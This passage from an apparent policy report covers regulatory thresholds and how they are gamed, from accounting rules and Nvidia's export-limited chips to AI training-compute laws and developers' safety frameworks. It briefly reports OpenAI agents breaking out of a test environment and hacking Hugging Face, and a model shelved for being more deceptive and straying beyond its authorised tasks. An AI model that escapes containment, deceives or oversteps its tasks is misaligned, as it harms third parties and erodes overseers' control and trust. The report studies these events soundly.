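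Choosing factories at random made the estimate trustworthy, but it also removed the judgment that makes ordinary inspections work. The experiment is therefore better evidence about random inspections than about inspections in general. It need not conflict with the 15 percent fall that Hanna and Oliva found in the United States, where officials chose their targets. Hanna and Oliva also found larger cuts in industries where reducing pollution is usually cheap, as the theory of redesign and gaming predicts.

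### Exact tests and loose principles

Kaplow's theory of rules and standards does not settle whether people exploit precise rules more than vague ones. Accounting researchers have tested this, because accounting has both kinds of rule for the same transaction.

Leases are the standard example. A company that leases a machine for most of its useful life has more or less bought it on credit, and investors would want to see the debt. American rules used to require the company to record the lease as a purchase if it ran for at least 75 percent of the machine's useful life, while the international rule set the threshold at "the major part" of that life. For a machine that would last ten years, the American threshold was 90 months, so a company that signed for 89 could keep the debt off its balance sheet unless the lease met another test. Under the international rule, an auditor could reply that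 89 months out of 120 is plainly the major part.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments in which chief financial officers made a reporting decision under a more precise or a less precise standard. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively by choosing the treatment that made the company look better. They also agreed with one another more, which is surprising because the usual complaint about vague standards is that people interpret them differently. One possible reason is that when a standard sets an exact test, some people follow the number and others follow the economic reality.

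The experiments also varied the strength of the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee made the officers less aggressive under the precise standard but had no detectable effect under the loose one. If this holds in real companies, a regulator who prefers precise rules also needs stronger oversight.

*Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a later experiment, points out that earlier studies had looked only at people with short-term incentives, such as a bonus tied to this year's profit. When the incentives rewarded long-term goals instead, precise standards led to decisions that produced lower current income than loose standards did. So precision doesn't always raise reported profits. It may make it easier for managers to move the figures in whichever direction pays them, though the lower profits could also reflect honest caution.

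Officers in an experiment risk neither their jobs nor a lawsuit, so evidence from real companies is useful. For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one large accounting firm to recall clients they believed had tried to manipulate reported earnings. The auditors described 515 cases. The study found that when a standard was precise, managers were more likely to attempt this by structuring a transaction around the standard, as with the 89-month lease. Auditors were also less likely to make them correct the accounts in these cases, which makes sense because an auditor has little ground to object when a client has met the exact test.

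This survey lacks the protection of random assignment. Auditors can't recall attempts they never noticed, and they may remember the dramatic ones best. Still, the survey and the experiments have different weaknesses, and both found that precise standards attract lawful avoidance. The auditors were also more likely to demand corrections from small clients than large ones. This may be a milder form of the problem in Gujarat, since losing a large client costs more, but large companies may also have better arguments.

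### People and machines as checkers

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a laboratory experiment by researchers at Paderborn University in Germany, tested whether it matters if a person or a machine checks people's reports. Each participant privately drew a numbered card from an urn and typed the number into a computer. Participants had passed a comprehension test, so they knew they could misreport. A person verified the reports in some sessions and a machine did in others, and the researchers either explained how the verification worked or did not.

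When participants understood the checks, they cheated about equally whether a person or a machine ran them. When the checks were opaque, they cheated more if a machine ran them. Earlier cases, such as the published schedule for American air monitors, suggest that regulators should not let firms know *when* a test will happen. The Paderborn result gives reason to doubt that secrecy about *how* a test works will also deter cheating. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiment ran each opaque version in only two sessions, and people alone in a cubicle for 45 minutes differ greatly from a company with lawyers and engineers.

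### Where the results apply

The Gujarat audits are the strongest evidence in this group because the researchers followed real factories for two years and measured their pollution as well as what the auditors reported. The same conflict of interest exists in finance and much of product certification, where companies also hire and pay their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises this concern about audits of AI developers.

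The remedy may be harder to apply in other fields than the diagnosis. Rechecks worked because two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, which made a false reading easy to spot. Where experts disagree about how to measure a risk, a different second opinion doesn't prove that the auditor lied. Assigning a new auditor each year would also be costly in fields such as finance, where it takes time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues add that, over time, the people doing the rechecks might start colluding with the auditors.

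None of these experiments tested whether a ban changes what firms invent. The Gujarat factories could cut pollution with equipment already on the market, and the financial officers only had to classify a transaction. Testing invention would mean banning a substance for a random half of an industry's firms for perhaps a decade, which few legislatures would accept. Even then the comparison might fail, because unrestricted firms would buy or copy any cheaper substitute that a restricted firm found. The more the ban improved products, the smaller the difference between the two groups would look.

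## Numerical limits on AI chips and training compute

No regulator has assigned limits on AI at random, so researchers have to rely on chip designs, trade records and whatever AI companies disclose. Current limits apply to the power of chips and the amount of computation used in training. US export rules require chipmakers to get permission before selling chips above a set performance level to China. Laws in Europe and several American states put extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. Both thresholds are proxies, since neither a powerful chip nor a large training run does any harm by itself.

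### Chips built to the limit

The United States restricts chip sales to slow China's progress in military and advanced AI. The rules apply to chip makers, above all Nvidia, whose processors most AI developers use. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, began to require a licence for chips that crossed both a threshold for processing speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links leave them waiting for each other.

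The rule applied only to chips that reached both the computing-speed and link-speed thresholds. Nvidia's A100 had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and the newer H100 had 900. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose links ran at 400. The H800 did the arithmetic for AI training as fast as the H100. Nvidia could avoid the rule by slowing only the links, the feature its customers would miss least.

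In October 2023 BIS closed this route by replacing link speed in the test with two other measures. *Total processing performance* is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For example, a chip that does 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 296 × 8 = 2,368. *Performance density* is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it so that companies couldn't sell small, powerful pieces of silicon for customers to combine into one large processor.

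A data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more always fell under the rule. Between 2,400 and 4,800, it did so if its density was at least 1.6, and between 1,600 and 2,400 if its density was at least 3.2. A chip that scored below 1,600 escaped whatever its density. Nvidia designed three new chips for China:

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Line that would have caught it |
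| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Performance of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Performance of 1,600 |
| H100, for comparison | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Far over every line |

Each of the three chips was just under a different threshold, within 4 percent of it. Three weeks after the rule appeared, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples and would begin mass production within a month. Nvidia's designs changed when BIS changed the thresholds, just as the weights of Japanese cars changed when their thresholds did, so there is little doubt that Nvidia was designing to the rule.

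Whether this was gaming depends on which use of the chips worried the government. The H20's score is about 85 percent lower than the H100's, so it is much worse for training new models. Running a finished model usually depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, which the 2023 rule didn't limit. The H20 reads memory faster than the H100, and Patel, Nishball and Xie put it more than 20 percent ahead at running language models. The rule therefore reduced the chip's ability to train models but not its ability to run them. That gap mattered more over the next two years, as developers spent more of their computing power on running models.

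### From fixed lines to case-by-case licences

In April 2025 the US government stopped relying only on published thresholds and told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, now needed an export licence. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. That summer officials agreed to approve some sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which made the limit look more like a fee than a ban.

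*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank IFP, notes that Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip, apparently to help Chinese chip makers. A company that designs a product to meet one government's limit can still lose its market if another government bans the product.

In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for stronger chips, including the H200, an upgraded H100 that IFP rates as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It also caps sales to China at half of a product's American sales.

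This leaves little reason to design a chip only for China. Customers who can get an H200 won't want an H20, and the H200 already exists, so Nvidia has no design cost to recover. A company could build a new chip that scores 20,900, but a score under the limit now only gets an application considered, and officials can still refuse it or limit the quantity. Under the 2023 rule, a chip just under the limit could be sold freely, so getting within a few percent of it was very valuable.

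The rules had also controlled shipments of chips but placed few limits on who used them, so a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. That rule is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to know how customers will respond.

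Chips also reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024. The range is wide because outsiders have little information about the smuggling, which makes it hard to test the prediction that companies would turn to smuggling as BIS closed the lawful routes.

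### What the trade records show

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines changes in trade. It uses monthly exports of 32 kinds of semiconductor product from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. Its method, an extension of difference-in-differences, compares controlled products going to China with the same products going elsewhere and with uncontrolled semiconductor products going to China.

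After the controls, US exports of the targeted chips to China fell by about 21 percent, though this estimate is only weakly significant. A second method, which covers only products that companies kept exporting, gives a fall of 36 percent. Bonnet and colleagues calculated from these estimates that a moderate export tax of 4 to 7 percent would have had the same effect. A control that completely bars the best chips can look this mild in trade statistics because customs codes group those chips with many ordinary ones.

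US chip exports to China had also begun to fall in the second half of 2021, before the main rules, while exports to other countries held steady. The comparison with uncontrolled products accounts for some of this earlier decline, but not for a drop in Chinese demand specifically for the controlled chips. US export figures also leave out many of Nvidia's processors, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. The 25.8 percent fall in Taiwan's chip exports to China may be the better guide to what happened to advanced AI chips.

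The largest effect was on exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the other six economies, which rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion above the yearly average before the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the rise shrank to about 37 percent, which was still clearly different from zero. European exports of the equipment rose by 139 percent, Singapore's by 94 percent and Japan's by 65 percent. Taiwan's fell by 37.7 percent, probably because its industry is closely tied to American firms.

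Chinese buyers bought more machines in total rather than simply replacing American machines with ones from other countries, since US equipment exports showed no significant fall. In December 2023 China's equipment imports were nearly double those of a year earlier. Some of this was probably stockpiling, since the Dutch and Japanese governments were preparing controls of their own. Buyers who couldn't get the most advanced machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML reportedly ordered more of the models still allowed.

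China was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and the study can't fully separate the effects of that policy from those of the American one. Still, the timing suggests that the American controls contributed to a rise in equipment exports. These exports rose 28 percent after the October 2022 rules and 74 percent after the October 2023 rules, which took effect that November. No such rise followed the two earlier rounds, which covered only chips. The controls may therefore have reduced China's supply of foreign chips while encouraging it to buy the tools to make its own.

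### Efficiency research and the remaining gap

Chinese AI developers responded with research as well as purchases. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that described training its V3 model in a December 2024 technical report. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, very little for a model of that quality. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with the other chips, which partly made up for the H800's slower links. At least this piece of work was aimed directly at the loss of link speed caused by the 2022 rule.

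Most of DeepSeek's other savings are harder to credit to the export rules. V3 activates only a small part of its network for each word and does much of its arithmetic with short 8-bit numbers. Both methods save money on any chip, and American developers with unrestricted access to hardware were pursuing similar savings. The study of the 2007 export rule compared affected Chinese companies with unaffected ones. No unaffected group exists here, so nobody can say how much of this research would have happened without the export rules.

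Efficiency also doesn't close the hardware gap. IFP estimated that China would make only 1 to 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, did not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Supply outside China is also growing. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

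Better methods let a developer do more with the same chips, but DeepSeek published its methods, so competitors with far more chips can use them too. An efficiency gain helps a country catch up only while its rivals lack it. The controls seem to have produced some useful engineering in China without removing the disadvantage they were meant to impose.

IFP also estimated the effects of different export policies. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 6.7 times and near parity, depending on Chinese demand and how the chips were used. The think tank opposed the sales, and its figures rest on many assumptions. Limiting the performance of each chip restricts a country's total computing power only indirectly, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying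 more. IFP put the extra cost of matching an American training cluster with H200s at about 50 percent, which a government might well be willing to subsidise. A cap on the number of chips limits the total more directly, but it requires officials to count them.

### Thresholds for training compute

Legislators have also used numerical thresholds to decide which AI models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it seems dangerous.

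California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. Developers who train models above that threshold must publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and the duties are heavier for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law, *SB 53*, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two with a similar law in Illinois.

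In the EU and the three states, crossing the line brings legal duties but does not make a model illegal. The line is therefore a notch like the one that produced clusters of Japanese cars, but the penalty for crossing it is much smaller than a ban. The EU's line is also less rigid than California's because officials can decide that a model belongs on the other side of it.

Legislators narrowed the California bill before it passed. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they removed models below the compute threshold from its scope and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation, which makes it harder to keep a fixed number up to date.

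A compute threshold determines only which models a law covers, as an incident in 2026 showed. AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state judged the break-in to be below the law's reporting threshold. The law generally counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it. In November the state released proposals that include baseline standards for all AI developers, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). With such standards, developers would have less to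 gain from staying under the compute threshold.

### Is compute hard to game?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for using training compute as a proxy for risk. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, and the amount can be checked against chips and cloud bills. More compute has also meant more capable models, so a developer that uses less compute to escape the rule ends up with a weaker model, which is presumably less dangerous. California's thickness rule for plastic bags had no such protection against evasion. The paper recommended the threshold only as a first filter for choosing models to study more closely, and advised regulators not to use it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

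The argument holds as long as training methods stay the same, because a lab that uses a tenth of the compute with the same method will get a worse model. But methods improve quickly. Compute is one of the largest costs of developing a model, so companies look for ways to use less of it even when no law regulates it. Without regulation, carmakers had no such reason to lower their cars' official emissions. Compute can therefore fail as a proxy even if no one is trying to game it.

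In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put many models and tests on a single scale and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in September 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53, would take about an eighth as many in December 2026. More capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold each year.

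Rising spending on compute, by contrast, pushes more models over a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. So a fixed threshold might cover too many models, most of them ordinary by then, or miss capable ones trained with less compute, or do both in the same year. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

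### Anthropic's models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most capable models in the world at the time, had used under 10²⁶ operations. He added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. That casts some doubt on forecasts like Kumar and Manning's, which start from such estimates.

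Commenters on the forum LessWrong tried to work out what the statement covers. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶, and that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic had confirmed that the figure includes training after the initial stage. Another commenter in the thread points out that "most" allows the company's largest models to be above the line, and guesses that they are.

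Anthropic's statement is no evidence that the company kept its models small to escape the law. Training a model with fewer operations breaks no rule, and Anthropic announced the figure itself, so this isn't evasion. At most it could be avoidance, and only if the company chose a smaller run because of the threshold.

The company had little to gain from that. If its largest models are above the line, California's law already covers it as a developer, and keeping another model below the line would spare it only some duties specific to that model. It publishes long safety reports on its models anyway. The clusters in other industries also sat just inside the limit, while a developer whose model used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations gave up compute that the rule allowed. American companies also had good commercial reasons to save compute, much as DeepSeek did in China, where neither law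 applied.

Cost alone doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't do larger training runs either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak and might achieve a third of that in practice, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 80 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $170 million, or under 2 percent of one quarter's spending. Anthropic more likely wanted the chips for experiments and customers, or found that better methods gave it the capability it wanted with less compute.

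### Telling thrift from avoidance

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a company plans four training runs of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 2 × 10²⁶. If the company wants to avoid the law, it will trim the third run to just under the threshold and leave the others unchanged, since the last is too far over to be worth trimming. If the company has instead found a method that halves the compute it needs, the runs will shrink to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 × 10²⁶. A more efficient method reduces the compute of every run, while avoidance reduces only that of runs just above the threshold.

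Researchers would therefore want the training compute of every large model, including those never released. They could look for models bunched just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the American threshold of 10²⁶, since a developer that only wanted to save money would have no reason to stop at either. Training dates would also help, because runs trimmed to avoid a threshold should appear only after it was published. Planning documents would be better still, because they would show how large a company intended a run to be before it learned of the threshold.

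Outsiders have the most trouble seeing where the saved compute went. If a company cut the training run that the law counts but used more compute to prepare data for it, its total might not have fallen. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. Anthropic gave its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators see internal data. This is the most useful step so far towards distinguishing real reductions in compute from avoidance of the law, but researchers need other companies' figures for comparison. California's law won't supply them, because it exempts companies' incident reports and their assessments of internal risks from public-records requests. Even full disclosure would cover only a few dozen models a year, probably too few for a reliable bunching analysis.

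### What the count leaves out

When the EU drafted its AI law, the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that developers now get much of the improvement in their models from other work that the usual compute counts often miss.

One example is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and then uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10²⁵. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, but counting only its own training operations, it falls well below California's threshold. To address this, the version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a covered one if the distillation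 cost more than $5 million in compute.

Developers also train models further after the initial stage, often by rewarding them for solving problems correctly. California's definition counts this later training, and the EU's law mentions fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The gap in these laws is therefore narrower than Epoch AI's criticism suggests. Training split among several companies is harder to count. A second company might improve a freely available model just below the threshold, and neither company would have done enough training to cross it alone. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the maker's duties if the changes use more than a third of the original compute. This rule covers the largest modifications but adds another threshold that companies can stay under.

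Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses after training. Many recent models give better answers when they can work on a problem for longer, so a model's capability depends partly on how much compute its user pays for.

These weaknesses matter more for proposals that would use compute to enforce a slowdown. Several plans for international agreements rely on inspectors watching the few data centres large enough to train an advanced model. If such a model takes less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored sites could train it, which would make secret projects easier, as another commenter in the thread on backslashN's post argued. Spreading one run over several sites would strain the inspections further. These are forum comments written within a day of Anthropic's announcement, and the first commenter hoped to have misunderstood the implications. The reasoning still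 follows from a lower compute requirement, if the dangerous abilities also turn out to need less compute.

Some researchers would replace compute with a measure closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company could then no longer stay within the limit by training more efficiently, because the improvement would show up as lower loss. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for later training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company facing a limit on loss could therefore restrict its pretraining and put more effort into later training, where gains would not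 affect the measure.

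## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Training compute and pretraining loss are proxies for what a model can do. The largest AI developers have also written rules that directly address dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar ones. All three were voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, legislators in California, New York and the EU have since used them as a foundation for law.

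### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Each framework first describes an ability in words. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" level at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set a "critical capability level" at a model that could greatly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties.

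OpenAI's fixed baseline year matters because, if a company compared its model with whatever rival chatbots already offered, each new release would raise the baseline and no model would seem to add much.

The developer then tests for the ability. In one common design, volunteers with science degrees work on a task with the model's help while a second group has only the internet, and experts mark the results. If the first group scores 60 out of 100 and the second 40, the company's staff have to decide whether 20 points is significant help, because the threshold contains no number. In Kaplow's terms, the threshold is a standard rather than a rule, so a developer can't aim for a point just inside it the way Nvidia did with its chips. But the company decides for itself, without a judge, whether it has crossed the threshold.

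A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold must add safeguards or hold the model back. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model only if it was well short of the threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic calls these safeguards ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen questions and answers for signs of weapons work. They also include precautions against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any screening.

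### Safeguards that came with the thresholds

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold, but could no longer rule it out. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without firm evidence that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Japanese carmakers and Nvidia had stopped just short of the point where stricter requirements applied, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI adopted stricter safeguards before confirming that their thresholds had been reached.

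Anthropic had also planned for the threshold in October 2024, seven months before it needed the plan (Anthropic, 2026). The plan had four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for fixing new *jailbreaks*, the tricks users find to get past a model's safeguards. The access controls would let vetted users work under looser restrictions.

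In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A flat ban on the model would have cut off people who defend networks or study diseases, so the split makes it less harmful to keep these abilities from everyone else. The public's protection depends on Anthropic vetting applicants well and keeping the model's weights secure.

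The thresholds don't fully explain Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's current policy has four of them, covering two grades of chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and *misaligned* AI systems (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings. None concerns cybersecurity, so Anthropic built the cybersecurity half of Fable's special safeguards though no threshold required it. It might have built the other half anyway, to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. There is no similar company without a framework to compare it with.

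Some research is easier to trace to the framework. Anthropic's plans for its research threshold included getting better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic made the comparison itself, using bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers since April. Before any threshold required it, Anthropic also wrote its first report on whether its models might sabotage its work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described this report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future obligations.

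In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The standards concerned behaviour rather than ability, so they were not quite a capability threshold. But they worked as advocates of hard constraints hope, since OpenAI withheld a finished product because of its own tests. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders can't tell how much of the work in between went into fixing the faults.

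### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. These are some of the changes, with the reasons the company gave:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Six months between full rounds of tests instead of three; no fixed safety margin below a threshold | Frequent testing crowded out better testing; the science could not support a precise margin |
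| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger at this level was misuse by many users |
| February 2026 | The promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards became advice to the whole industry | If one company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |
| April 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
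| July 2026 | The research threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes | The threshold should catch progress that feeds on itself |

Some changes to the policy followed lapses. In its 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, so they may have underestimated the model's abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is believable for the three-day delay. But it responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests, and it dropped the safety margin after failing to show that its tests could measure one.

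The timing of other changes invites suspicion. Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it increasingly struggled to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold then in force, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. The July change took effect a week before the date that its next risk report covered.

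Each stated reason is plausible by itself, and thresholds should be open to correction. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to keep ways of updating thresholds and, where necessary, replacing the underlying measure. But honest corrections should sometimes make a policy stricter, and Anthropic's did so mainly by letting more people examine a risk, while loosening what the company must do about it. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring itself to disclose when it had cut material from a public report.

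The February rewrite drew the most criticism. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), MarketNews' summary of Anthropic's announcement, the company said that thresholds had proved blurrier than expected, governments were moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the highest safety levels alone.

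### If a rival goes first

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor has such a model or will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. A single competitor can void either promise, by having or nearing such a model in the first case or by failing to contain the risk in the second. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have either kind of evidence, as it concedes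 in the policy. Anthropic adds that it may still pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

These clauses let a promise lapse when competition is fiercest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners, though the argument for them has some force. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, which raises the cost of holding a model back, just as an expensive substitute raises the cost of redesign. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties to impose on one another.

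### The first test of the research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost. It also applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

The pace doubles when one year brings as much growth as two normal years would. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and training methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold. Anthropic measures the normal pace over at least three generations of models.

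In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw the unredacted version. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the example above, that is about 76-fold growth, compared with the 81-fold growth that would meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

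The figure of 1.97 is a single estimate, and its uncertainty is far wider than the 0.03 gap to the limit of 2, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic was keeping just under the limit, like the products that cluster just inside a legal line. The company also stated on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The statement appeared in its filing to sell shares, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement on the company's website. Companies that leave important facts out of such filings risk being sued, so securities law may have contributed as much as the framework to the disclosure.

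Under the policy, Anthropic had promised ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its critical AI development, systematic checks on Claude's behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside party would review. The policy did not require a halt, whereas the 2023 version would have required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

Yet three weeks later Anthropic slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described voluntary steps towards the laws he wants, which include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), a Slashdot repost of a TechCrunch article. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's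 next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a broader pause in the general release of new advanced models.

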